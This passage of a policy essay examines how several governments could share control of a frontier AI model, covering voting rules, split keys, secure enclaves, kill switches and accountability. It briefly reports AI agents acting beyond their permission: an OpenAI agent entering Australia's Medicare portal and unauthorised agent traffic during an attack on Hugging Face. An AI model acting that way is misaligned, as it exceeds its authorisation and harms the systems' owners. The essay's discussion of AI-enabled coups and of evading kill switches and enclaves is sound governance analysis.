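| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is decisive in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their power is 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because A needs only one partner and either B or C is enough. Hahn gets the same ratio of 4:1:1 for members with two, one and one votes.

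A small change in the quota can affect power more than a large change in votes. At a quota of 52, A and C can no longer pass anything together, so A and B each have half the power and C has none. At a quota of 100, each of the three has a third of the power.

The index treats every order as equally likely, but governments have regular allies and opponents. If A would never side with C, C has no power in practice, despite its score of 1/6. The index also does not measure how easily a group can act. Five equal controllers each have a fifth of the power whether three or all five must approve, but they would wrongly refuse 0.86 per cent of safe requests if three must approve and 41 per cent if all five must.

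### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council is the best-known body with vetoes. A substantive decision needs the support of nine of its fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it. By the Shapley-Shubik index, each permanent member has 19.6 per cent of the voting power and each of the other ten has 0.19 per cent.

By 7 April 2026, permanent members of the UN Security Council had cast 320 vetoes and blocked 265 proposals, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and then Russia cast 156 of the vetoes, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18. Vetoes outnumber blocked proposals because several members can veto the same one, as the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains. A permanent member's "no" normally doesn't count as a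 veto if the proposal would have failed anyway for lack of votes.

The number of vetoes cast understates the veto's effect, because countries often drop proposals they expect a permanent member of the UN Security Council to block. Security Council Report's *The Veto* observes that permanent members use the veto to defend their national interests, sometimes over a single issue. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* list includes two American vetoes on the Middle East in 2025, both of resolutions that the other fourteen members had voted for.

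Sixty of the vetoes concerned applications to join the UN, which are a little like requests for access. The Soviet Union cast 51 of them, mostly against countries friendly to the West, while Western countries withheld support from Soviet allies. In December 1955 the two sides admitted sixteen countries together. This looks much like the bargaining that Buchanan and Tullock predicted. Applicants such as Italy and Ireland had waited for years for reasons that had little to do with their merits.

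The Council's record also supports Tsebelis's point about distance. It had adopted fewer than 650 resolutions by the end of 1989 and has adopted more than 2,100 since, though the number of vetoes stayed at five. The end of the Cold War brought the permanent members closer together, but it also gave the Council more conflicts to deal with.

A veto can end a measure or preserve it, depending on whether the measure expires without renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed a renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed the following month when its mandate ran out. The sanctions had no end date, so they stayed in force, and Russia could not lift them without the consent of the other permanent members of the Security Council. If an AI oversight body had to renew its inspectors' mandate but not its restrictions, a veto could similarly end the inspections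 and leave the restrictions in place.

### The IMF's 85 per cent rule

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, weights members' votes largely by the size of their economies. Changes to members' quotas, the financial shares that determine most of their votes, require 85 per cent of the vote. The United States is the only country that can block such a change alone, with about 16.5 per cent of the vote, roughly 1.5 percentage points above the blocking threshold.

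In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that would double the quotas and move voting power towards China and other growing economies. The US administration supported it, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and the reform took effect the following month. The formal US veto thus gave Congress a veto as well, although Congress took no part in the IMF's own discussions.

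The IMF kept working during the delay because ordinary lending didn't need an 85 per cent majority. This is good evidence for using different thresholds for different decisions. The delay also shows the danger of requiring a very large majority to change voting shares, because a country can then protect a veto that its share of the world economy no longer justifies. Voting shares that an AI coalition fixed in 2026 might be badly out of date long before its members could agree on new ones.

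### The two keys for Thor

The simplest form of shared control has two parties and requires both to approve. Britain and the United States used it for the 60 American-made Thor missiles, with American nuclear warheads, that the Royal Air Force operated between 1959 and 1963. Under a 1958 agreement, both governments had to consent to a launch. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

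If each government had independently had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, they would have launched in 1 per cent of the cases where they shouldn't have and failed to launch in 19 per cent of the cases where they should have. Few people would object to that trade-off for a nuclear weapon. Neither government ever ordered a launch, and Britain retired the missiles in 1963.

This outcome is weak evidence that the dual key worked well, because neither government is known to have wanted a launch that the other refused. The keys also covered only the last step. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, British crews prepared 59 of the 60 missiles for launch without any American turning a key. Each country also had other nuclear weapons it could use without the other's consent. Requiring two governments to approve a model's release would leave a similar gap if either could train the model,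 use it internally or release a different one on its own.

### Approvals as a barrier to a coup

A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups fear that AI could do enough of their work to make most of them unnecessary. A president or chief executive who alone controlled the best models might then face few obstacles. If access required several approvals, that leader would have to persuade, threaten or replace the other controllers, any of whom could refuse or warn the public.

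This is a good reason not to let one person decide, even someone who would judge ordinary requests well. But the approvals must come from people the leader cannot dismiss. In an emergency, requiring signatures from three ministers whom the president can fire is probably no safer than requiring one. Joint control would also not stop a coup that the controllers planned together.

The barrier works only for models under joint control and only until other models catch up. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a small group could then attack important computer networks at a critical moment, without the overwhelming force that a coup once needed. Even before then, controllers who approve a model to defend government networks may not notice if an official starts using it to attack the opposition's networks.

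A leader can also use the rule against the people trying to stop a coup. If every controller has a veto, the leader can deny a parliament or an election commission the tools it needs to defend its networks. If any controller can order an emergency stop, the leader can switch those tools off when they are most needed. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring a second controller, from another country, to confirm any stop that affects courts, legislatures or election officials. That would slow the response to a genuine emergency, since the second controller might not be available immediately.

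## Whether shared control can be enforced

Voting rules work only if the party that runs the computers, the host, obeys them. If nine governments vote to withdraw a model that runs on machines in Virginia, someone there has to switch it off, and the host may prefer to keep it running. The other parties could respond in court or by cutting off trade, or they could arrange beforehand that the host cannot run the model without them.

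### Splitting a key

The usual technical proposal is to encrypt the file of weights and divide the key, a very long secret number, among the controllers. The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Its simplest form relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Take a key of 7 that any two of three controllers should be able to recover. Whoever sets up the scheme, called the dealer, picks a random slope, here 4, and draws the line 7 + 4x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Each controller gets one point on the line:

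- A, at x = 1, gets 7 + 4 = 11, which leaves 0.
- B, at x = 2, gets 7 + 8 = 15, which leaves 4.
- C, at x = 3, gets 7 + 12 = 19, which leaves 8.

The key is the value of the line at x = 0. If A and B combine their shares, they find that the line rises by 4 in one step. Going back one step from A's share gives 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11, so the key is 7. A and C find a rise of 8 over two steps, which gives the same slope and key.

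B alone knows only that the line passes through 4 at x = 2. If the key were 0, a slope of 2 would fit. If it were 1, a slope of 7 would fit, because 1 + 14 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Each of the eleven possible keys has exactly one slope that fits. The dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven keys remain equally likely, and a faster computer would not help B narrow them down. Real schemes replace 11 with an enormous number, since anyone could try eleven keys by hand. When more parties must agree, they use curves with more random terms. The six-of-nine rule in MacAskill's plan would need five.

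The scheme assumes that everyone is honest when they combine shares. If B hands in 5 instead of 4, A and B calculate the wrong key, 6, and the file stays locked. A cannot tell whether B lied or the dealer made a mistake. Methods that let holders check one another's shares have existed since the 1980s. The dealer is a bigger worry because the dealer knows the whole key.

Threshold decryption removes the need for a dealer. The parties create the key jointly, and each keeps its own part. To decrypt, each party contributes a partial decryption, so nobody ever assembles the whole key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates this with three sites jointly fitting a small statistical model. Their results matched the unencrypted calculation to within two trillionths. All three sites had to take part, so any one of them could have blocked the result.

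### After the weights are decrypted

Both methods protect the weights only until the controllers agree to use them. To run the model in the ordinary way, the host needs the decrypted weights in its machines' memory. It can copy them from there and keep using the copy after the controllers vote to withdraw the model. A split key therefore lets its holders veto the first use but gives them very little power to stop later use.

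The developer also had the unencrypted weights while training the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a remedy called model locking, in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and an international body issues the key. The developer could train and test the model but could not use it elsewhere without permission. The proposal would use locking to delay or control deployment and would combine it with limits on training, because a locked model may still be dangerous to its own developers.

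To keep control after the first use, the controllers need a way to run the model without giving the host a copy.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, that the machine's owner cannot see into. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip, which uses them to encrypt data leaving the processor. A remote user can also check that the enclave comes from a genuine manufacturer and is running the expected software, a process called attestation.

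Controllers could combine attestation with a split key. Each controller would send its share only to an enclave that had proved it was running software they had all approved. The enclave would rebuild the key and decrypt the weights internally, so the host would not see them even though it owned the machine. The approved software could require certain safeguards, or stop after ninety days unless the controllers renewed their permission.

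Shared control has been enforced in a small trial. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the nonprofit OpenMined set up a secure enclave for Anthropic and Britain's AISI. Anthropic supplied a model and AISI supplied questions about biology. Either side could refuse any computation, and the enclave produced certificates that it had run only the code both had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone can download, and Beers and Toner expect the largest models to need significant engineering work.

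Speed is no longer a serious obstacle. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on eight Nvidia B200 chips with confidential computing on and off. With well-configured software, it slowed responses to requests by about 1 to 3 per cent, though ordinary configurations lost 30 to 40 per cent. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, lost 11 per cent of its speed on short inputs and 2 per cent on long ones. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar losses of 4 to 8 per cent on Nvidia's older H100.

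Neither result shows that the protection would hold against a determined host. Asad and Grunseid measured only its overhead on a single machine, and they expect protection to be harder when a model runs across several machines. In April 2026 Gomes judged enclaves practical for smaller models but not yet for frontier ones, because the protection had to extend fully to the AI chips. The later measurements suggest that the overhead of doing this is now acceptable, but they address only part of his concern.

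The controllers also have to trust the chip maker. Intel and Nvidia, whose products Asad and Grunseid tested, are American companies, so allies who used them to restrain the US government would be relying on firms it can give orders to. The host also has the chips in its own building and can study them for as long as it likes. An enclave probably protects well against a curious cloud company but less well against a government with its own laboratories.

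Even the ninety-day limit is hard to enforce, because the enclave needs a clock that the host can't turn back and a way to detect whether the host has restored a copy of the system from before the permission expired. Gomes cites Keyfort, a research system that adds both to one type of enclave with about 750 lines of code. Keyfort's reported results are for enclaves holding up to 16 kilobytes of data, while a frontier model may fill hundreds of gigabytes.

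### Computing on shares

The controllers can avoid relying on a chip maker by computing with their separate shares and never putting the weights back together, so that no one sees them. If the 7 in the earlier example is one of the model's weights and the model has to multiply it by 3, A, B and C each multiply their own share by 3, which gives 0, 1 and 2 modulo 11. The line through A's and B's new points has a slope of 1 and passes through 10 at x = 0. This is correct because 7 × 3 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11.

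Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, is close to ideal for joint control. Every answer requires enough controllers to take part, so the model stops if too few are willing to continue.

However, it is extremely slow, because a language model also performs steps that are not simple multiplications, and for these the parties have to exchange many messages. *Comet* (2025) reports that two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, both took more than an hour to produce 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), and that communication took up over 90 per cent of the time. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that another early system took about five minutes per token for a model of that size. At that speed, a 300-token repair for the hospital network's software would take 25 hours, even with a model far smaller than frontier models.

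The field has improved, but not for models as large as the leading ones. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that use this method or related encryption. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The paper projects that a 70-billion-parameter model would need minutes to hours per token. These figures are rough because only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable.

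Most of these systems also assume that the parties follow the protocol, even if they try to learn more than they should, but a host that would ignore a vote might also break the protocol. Some designs tolerate cheating, but they are substantially less efficient. Some faster schemes scramble the data instead of encrypting it, and Das and colleagues report that attackers have recovered weights from such schemes.

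### Dividing the model itself

An approach that takes less computation is to give each party some of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Each party runs its layers and passes the result to the next. In 2023 a system called Petals used this method to let people pool their computers, and such systems reached about six tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. However, a participant who gathered all the layers would have the whole model.

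*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by repeatedly changing the layers in ways that cancel out. In a simplified version, one party multiplies a number by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, for a total factor of 30. They can change these factors to 12 and 2.5, and later to 3 and 10, without affecting the total. But a thief who takes the first party's 12 now and the second party's 10 after the next change gets a useless total of 120. Long and colleagues do the same with large random matrices, which they then discard so that nobody can easily undo the changes.

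The experiments covered training models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters in this way and running finished models with up to 1 billion. For the 1-billion model, changing the layers every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to response times and 10 per cent to memory use, and 10,000 changes barely affected answer quality. Someone who had collected mismatched layers needed at least 60 per cent of the original training effort to make them work together. The experiments were simulated on a single machine, so the overhead over real networks is unknown.

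The method would suit a coalition less well than these figures suggest. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker has only a small fraction of the machines. But in MacAskill's plan, half of the computing power is in the United States, the country the allies most want to restrain. Long and colleagues also admit that participants could find it harder to inspect or disable the model. Embedded evaluators who needed to see the model's internal activity would need every party's help.

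### Data centres in several countries

MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, puts half of the data centres in the United States to make the project more attractive to the US government, and relies on kill switches and encryption to guard against an American takeover. Having the other half abroad might also help, depending on what each site holds. If every site has a usable copy of the weights, any host government can seize one and run the model, so each additional host country increases the opportunities for seizure. If each site has only some of the layers, the model stops when one site withdraws, but data must cross borders for every token.

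Location mainly affects how much computing power a government keeps if it breaks the agreement. With half of the machines, the United States could serve about half as many users, or the same users more slowly, and that loss may not deter it from doing so. MacAskill does not estimate the extra cost of placing machines abroad, but he notes that electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries.

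| Method | What the controllers must trust | Largest model tested, and cost | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | The chip maker, the approved software and the chip's resistance to its host | 397 billion parameters; 2–11% slower | Chips on sale; joint approval tried with GPT-2 |
| Computing on shares | That too few parties collude and, usually, that all follow the protocol | 13 billion; about 5 minutes per token in an early 7-billion test | Research only |
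| Dividing the model, with changing layers | That most participants are honest and none has a large share of the machines | About 1.5 billion in training; in use, 1 billion, with 3% slower responses and 10% more memory | Simulation only |
| Data centres in several countries | Each host government | No test or estimate in MacAskill's plan | Possible to build, but needs an agreement |

### What a kill switch can stop

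A kill switch is a device that cuts the power, erases the weights or destroys the key. It works only on the machines it is connected to, so it does not affect a stolen copy, a copy that a partner already runs or a rival model of similar ability. It also cannot reverse what the model has already done. If an AI agent has planted software on someone else's network, the software keeps running after the agent stops.

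The host can also disconnect a switch in its own building. Foreign leaders who hold the controls would then discover in an emergency that the controls don't work. A switch is more dependable if the machines are on the holder's own territory, or if they stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue, as in Bostrom's scheme of signed messages.

Destroying parts of a split key avoids some of these problems. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, an online proposal, describes training and running a model entirely under encryption. Custodians would each hold part of the key needed to give the model questions or read its answers. If the model misbehaved, they would destroy enough parts to make the rest useless. If the key requires six of nine parts, four holders must destroy theirs to disable it, so no single holder can use the threat for blackmail. Stolen copies of the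 model would also become useless, because they need the same key.

The proposal acknowledges that the computing required would make such a model uncompetitive. Das and colleagues cite an estimate that one form of encrypted computing takes roughly 10,000 times as long as normal computing. One commenter objected that a physical switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would achieve nearly the same, and that somebody could threaten enough of the key holders. The proposed answer is to keep the key holders anonymous, which would protect them from threats but also prevent others from questioning them. Destroying a key is also permanent, so after a false alarm the hospitals would have to wait for a new model.

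If any one of nine leaders can stop a model, an outsider can stop it by breaking into the least careful of their nine offices. If each office has an independent 1 per cent chance of a break-in during a year, the chance that at least one is broken into is 8.6 per cent, but the chance that at least two are is only 0.3 per cent. Requiring two leaders to act would therefore make an outside attack much less likely to succeed, but it would add some delay in an emergency. If the system instead stops when permissions fail to arrive, an outsider may be able to trigger it by interrupting communications. The controllers could allow a grace period of a few days, but a host that wanted to ignore them could then keep running the model for those days.

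Attackers who want to harm the hospitals may find the switch more useful than the model, because they could turn off the defence tool before breaking in. Controllers should therefore protect the switch at least as carefully as the weights, and keep an older defence tool that the switch cannot turn off.

### Contracts, licences, chips and markets

Legal and economic pressure can be applied without new technology. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter was enough to make Anthropic disable two models, because the company could be prosecuted in the United States.

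The methods differ mainly in whom they can reach:

- **Contracts** work well between companies. A developer can make a trusted partner promise not to share a model, and sue if it does. They are much weaker against a host government, which may be able to change its own law, and damages do not retrieve a copied file.
- **Export licences** can stop a supply within hours, but the power belongs to the exporting government. Allies cannot use American licences to make Washington respect a vote.
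- **Chip supply** gives some allies real influence over Washington, and Forethought suggests that they could even threaten to supply China instead. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, though, so cutting off supplies does more to limit the next model than to end access to the current one.
- **Market access** matters in proportion to the sales at stake. The European Union already has powers of this kind, and a coalition could ban the AI products of any member that broke its agreement. A ban also hurts the coalition's own users, including hospitals that depend on the banned model.

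MacAskill admits that many of the threats open to allies are far from likely at present. He argues that these threats might not need to be very credible, because his plan requires little of the United States and leaves it in charge of most decisions. His argument is plausible for getting the United States to join, but less so if the country later has the most powerful AI in the world and the allies ask it to turn that AI off.

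Sanctions are also slow, and a government may accept heavy losses for something it considers vital to its security. But sanctions can apply to conduct that no device can control. For example, a key or enclave can't stop a host from unplugging the machine, but a court can order a developer to keep serving the hospitals it has a contract with.

Combining the two kinds of enforcement would help. An agreement could require the host to send the other controllers a fresh attestation every day and treat a missing attestation as a breach. The other controllers would then know within a day that something was wrong, and could suspend chip deliveries while the host still needed them. Acheson's committee relied on a similar early warning in its plan for atomic energy.

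### What technology can bind today

With equipment available in 2026, several parties can keep a model encrypted until enough of them agree to decrypt it, provided that nobody has an unencrypted copy. If they also trust the chip maker, they can probably control which software runs with a large model on a single protected machine. They could then require safeguards and make permission expire, although such a joint system is still unproven with a frontier model.

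The controllers can only partly restrict who uses the model. An enclave can check a customer's credentials against a list that all the controllers have signed, but it can't detect whether an approved company is using the model on behalf of someone who is not on the list. The controllers would still need contracts and inspections for that.

The remaining decisions depend on the host's compliance. A host can train another model outside the agreement, use a copy it made earlier, or refuse to serve a customer the other parties have all approved. The American restrictions of 2026 had no joint technical lock, as far as is publicly known, and worked because the developers obeyed them.

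Shared control is easier to enforce if the parties agree to it before training begins, because they can then require the chips to encrypt the weights from the start. If they agree afterwards, the developer will already have unencrypted copies. It can promise to delete them, but the other parties would have no reliable way to check that it had deleted them all.

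## Accountability to people who did not choose the controllers

Suppose five governments, not including Spain, share control of a cyber-defence model. They judge each request independently, their rule requires three approvals, and the host follows the decision. They vote three to two to refuse the Spanish hospital network's request. All five have kept to the agreement, and each can explain its vote to its own parliament. But the hospitals' patients can't question any of them, and if criminals shut down an operating theatre the following month, none of the five governments faces any consequences.

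The missing element is accountability, which *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes from checks and balances. Checks and balances, such as vetoes, work before a decision takes effect by requiring people with different interests to cooperate. Accountability works afterwards, when someone with a recognised right to do so judges the decision against an accepted standard and can impose a penalty. Fear of the penalty may improve later decisions, but controllers have little reason to fear people who cannot impose one.

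Checks may fail to protect outsiders at all. Grant and Keohane discuss networks of officials from different governments, such as central bankers and securities regulators, who settle common policies among themselves. These officials may restrain one another if their interests differ, but if their interests are alike, their cooperation can easily become collusion against everyone else. The founders might likewise collude against the Brazilian company that wanted to compete with their firms.

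### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in Justinian's Roman law code that what touches all must have the approval of all. It illustrates the principle with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries would gain and others would suffer worse storms. The harmed countries have no vote in Texas, so they send spies and eventually soldiers. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project would be in much the same position as those countries.

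The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern wording and thought it was probably the best general rule of inclusion. He also saw that people who pay more tax could use it to claim more votes on taxation, because the decision affects them more. A city might need one electorate for schools and another for building permits. A Latin American friend told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

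The political philosopher Robert Goodin proposes the most demanding version in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. He would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. He includes everyone who might be affected because nobody can list those who will be until the decision is made. If the controllers refuse the hospitals, the refusal affects Spanish patients. If they agree and a thief obtains the model's findings, the approval may affect customers of a bank in Kenya, who would have no vote if the electorate included only the patients.

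This settles whom to include, but only by including everyone. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's version as the only coherent one but objects that it defeats the principle's original purpose of drawing the boundaries of decision-making groups. It also points out that if people have votes because of their interests, it is far from obvious that those votes should be equal.

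*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* raises a moral difficulty as well, objecting that arguments for global democracy do not specify what is wrong with affecting someone. If the hospitals get the model, a Spanish security company may lose them as customers. The decision affects the company but doesn't wrong it, and few people would give the company a say just because it is affected.

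The rival all-subjected principle avoids this by giving a say only to the people a decision binds. Andrić (2020) sets out a version in which people should be entitled to take part in a democratic decision if and only if it legally binds them. Other philosophers use coercion as the criterion instead. Either version produces a smaller and more clearly defined electorate, but it can leave out the people with the most to lose. The American order of June 2026 bound Anthropic but imposed no duty on Spanish patients, so those patients would have no claim to a say in it.

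The principle is a stronger objection to a worldwide ban. If Kenya joined the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, a researcher in Nairobi could object that its limits on training applied to her even though nobody she elected had helped make them.

Even the narrower principle extends further than its supporters may want. American export rules bind foreign companies that resell American chips, so the principle would seem to give those companies' owners a say in American law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in even the most credible account of what it means to be subject to a law. They suggest that the principle may be best treated as part of the all-affected principle. This is reasonable, since a legal duty is one way a decision can affect someone.

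Neither principle has to lead to a vote. Fung and Gray list weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak or a duty on decision makers to review the effects on particular people. They also describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a "tripwire", under which someone should investigate when a decision damages important interests of people who have no influence over it. That seems the most workable use for access decisions. The controllers would only need to notice that a refusal had left a hospital exposed and let the hospital respond, without having to define a world electorate.

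### Those who gave the power and those who live with it

Grant and Keohane express the same disagreement as two models of accountability. In the delegation model, people with power answer to whoever entrusted them with it. In the participation model, they answer to the people their actions affect. A national election fits both models, because voters both give the government its power and live under its laws. Beyond the nation, the people who grant power and the people affected by it are usually different groups.

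Governments created and financed the World Bank, and the richest have the most votes. Senior officials who badly antagonise the US government have had to resign, which is how delegation is supposed to work. The Bank also says it wants to make public services more accountable to poor people. By the same logic, poor people should have more power over the Bank itself, and they might want quite different things from the US Treasury.

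Delegation creates a clear chain of responsibility but offers nothing to people outside it. Much of the power over frontier AI was never delegated. No public authorised Anthropic or OpenAI to build the models on which foreign hospitals might depend. The American government has a mandate from its voters, but Grant and Keohane warn that even democracies act in a biased way towards noncitizens. If the Commerce Department answered more closely to American voters, it might become even less willing to take a risk for the sake of Spanish patients.

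Participation rightly starts with the people affected, but they are hard to identify. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could join the deliberations of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. No worldwide public has agreed on who belongs to it, who may speak for it or what counts as an abuse. Grant and Keohane conclude that a good system should combine both models, and they identify seven mechanisms already at work in world politics. The examples in this table apply those mechanisms to the refused hospitals.

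| Mechanism | Example | Could the patients use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A minister dismisses an official who ignored the request | No |
| Supervisory | Member governments replace the head of the joint body | Only if Spain were a member and acted for them |
| Fiscal | A parliament withholds the body's budget | Only through a country that pays for it |
| Legal | A court cancels a refusal that broke the body's rules | Only if foreigners could sue |
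| Market | The hospitals move to another supplier | Indirectly, if a good alternative exists |
| Peer | Other governments stop cooperating with the controllers | No |
| Public reputation | Newspapers report that the refusal led to an attack | Yes, but the controllers may not care |

The most powerful controllers are the hardest to hold accountable. Grant and Keohane find that powerful states face little consistent outside accountability except through other states' opinions and their own reputations. France, Germany and Russia tried to use both to stop the United States from going to war in Iraq in 2003, but failed.

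### Allies and foreign users in 2026

European organisations wanted access to Mythos well before the American government restricted it. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would widen access, which RUSI interprets partly as an attempt to make amends with them. Ten days later the American government ordered restrictions on foreign users' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order made no exception even for the other Five Eyes countries, so a British intelligence analyst was treated like any other foreigner.

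America's European allies had a chance to object in person while the order was still in force, when their heads of government met President Trump, Dario Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian, France. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order. The meeting produced general remarks about collaboration and news that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to assess the severity of flaws in AI models. The company and the American government were already negotiating, without the Europeans.

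The excluded users could turn to several parties, but none could give them what they wanted. A European customer could demand whatever its contract with Anthropic promised, such as notice or a refund, but the company could not lawfully restore the service. Foreigners could not vote in American elections, and the export statute leaves even American companies little chance against the government in court. Foreign users could demand that their own governments apply diplomatic pressure or fund an alternative.

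The European Union could demand more, but it could not demand continued access to a model. RUSI cites Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which let the European Commission require documents from a developer and evaluate its models, with independent experts if necessary. Neither these powers nor the Commission's power to restrict a model obliges a developer to supply European hospitals or requires the US government to allow it.

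In 2026, ITPro relayed a report that Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for safety. The block on British testing of American models reportedly ended later. Such a block affects people who never use the model, because they lose an independent source of information about its dangers. The Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, so it could ask for access but had no legal power to require it. A statutory right like the Commission's would help, although RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator.

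Foreigners can also ask a developer to go to court on their behalf. In an earlier dispute over Europe's dependence on American technology, Microsoft promised to sue if any government ordered it to suspend its European services. Such a promise gives foreign users a litigant with money, lawyers and a right to be heard. But a developer that depends on the US government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did.

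People who did not choose the controllers can instead stop relying on their systems. RUSI reports that a group of British companies, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and it describes regional models in Latin America, Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. It doubts that any country can become fully independent this way. Leaving hurts the developer, which loses sales, much more than it hurts the US government, which made the decision.

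### A hearing after the harm

An Australian case tests what an affected country can do after something goes wrong. An OpenAI agent reportedly entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a parliamentary hearing followed. Australians who use Medicare had no part in OpenAI's decision to let the agent run, and Australia did not share control of the model.

A parliamentary hearing provides answerability, because elected members can ask why the agent was running, who was watching it and when the company warned Australian officials, and put the replies on the public record. They can also question their own officials about the portal's security, which may be more productive because those officials answer to Australian ministers.

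Accountability requires the replies to have consequences. The Australian parliament can change Australian law, and the government can refuse to buy OpenAI's products, but neither can dismiss the company's managers or decide how it supervises agents in California. A hearing also comes too late to prevent the entry. A hearing would be more useful if an agreement already required the developer to report such incidents to the affected country within a fixed time. Members of parliament could then check the company's account against a record made before anyone knew there would be a hearing.

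### "Who Can Say No?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint that has not passed a journal's peer review, is the most direct recent attempt to say what such a record should contain. It defines control as the practical ability of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome. The definition also requires them to answer for failing to use that ability when they should have. An evaluator who can only publish a warning does not have control in this sense.

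They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person inside the organisation can refuse, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Who checks the decision from outside, and what power do they have if they disagree?
3. What will happen if AI systems build new ones faster than people can check them?

They require four things in every answer, to keep public relations staff from replying with general assurances. The answer must name a person, not a committee or job title. It must give the date the arrangement started or will start. It must include a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

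For the third question, they suggest publishing how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. They don't claim that checking must be faster than building. The danger is "review debt", in which a developer starts the next model before anyone has dealt with the problems found in the last one. They cite the attack on Hugging Face as an example of this kind of delay. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July.

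A company could publish its answers without waiting for its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave the harder steps for later, first a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop certain actions, then legislation. This is practical. The demand for a name would also expose a weakness in the White House Accord, which relies on a committee of each company's board.

But the test measures control much better than accountability to affected people. The American order of June 2026 would nearly pass. A named official, Howard Lutnick, signed the order on a known date, and the stop worked. If his department had added a few numbers, its answer might have been complete, but foreign users would still have had no say. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that a record provides only answerability unless it can lead to a correction or a penalty. They also propose an independent body of five to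 seven members to judge the answers. One seat is for a sector that uses AI, and a hospital manager might fill it, but no seat is reserved for patients.

The evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. Rosenbacke and colleagues say they "code" fifty older mechanisms against their questions and find that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. The mechanisms range from football referees and juries to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. But the list gives only each mechanism's name, its relevance, a short description and a reference. It doesn't show who started the mechanism or whether they waited for anyone, and the paper describes no method for coding this. One of the fifty, the inspection of missile sites under a 1987 treaty, plainly required both the United States and the Soviet Union to agree.

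They also chose the examples to illustrate principles they already held, and they acknowledge that the list is not evidence that a mechanism would work for AI. They do include failures, such as Enron's auditor, which approved the company's accounts, and Boeing, which did much of the checking of its own 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Other examples have more than one possible explanation. The Catholic Church created saints faster after it weakened the office of the devil's advocate in 1983, but it also had a pope who wanted more saints.

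Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could gain if companies adopted the idea. This doesn't make the questions bad, but the case for them rests on argument and analogy. We would learn more from a trial with one willing developer than from another fifty examples.

Only a few of the mechanisms give power to the people affected. Informed consent lets a patient refuse treatment, and Sweden's ombudsman has investigated complaints against the state since the early nineteenth century. These two mechanisms come closer to what the Spanish patients lack than a better-documented chain of command would.

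### Information, a right to be heard and a reply

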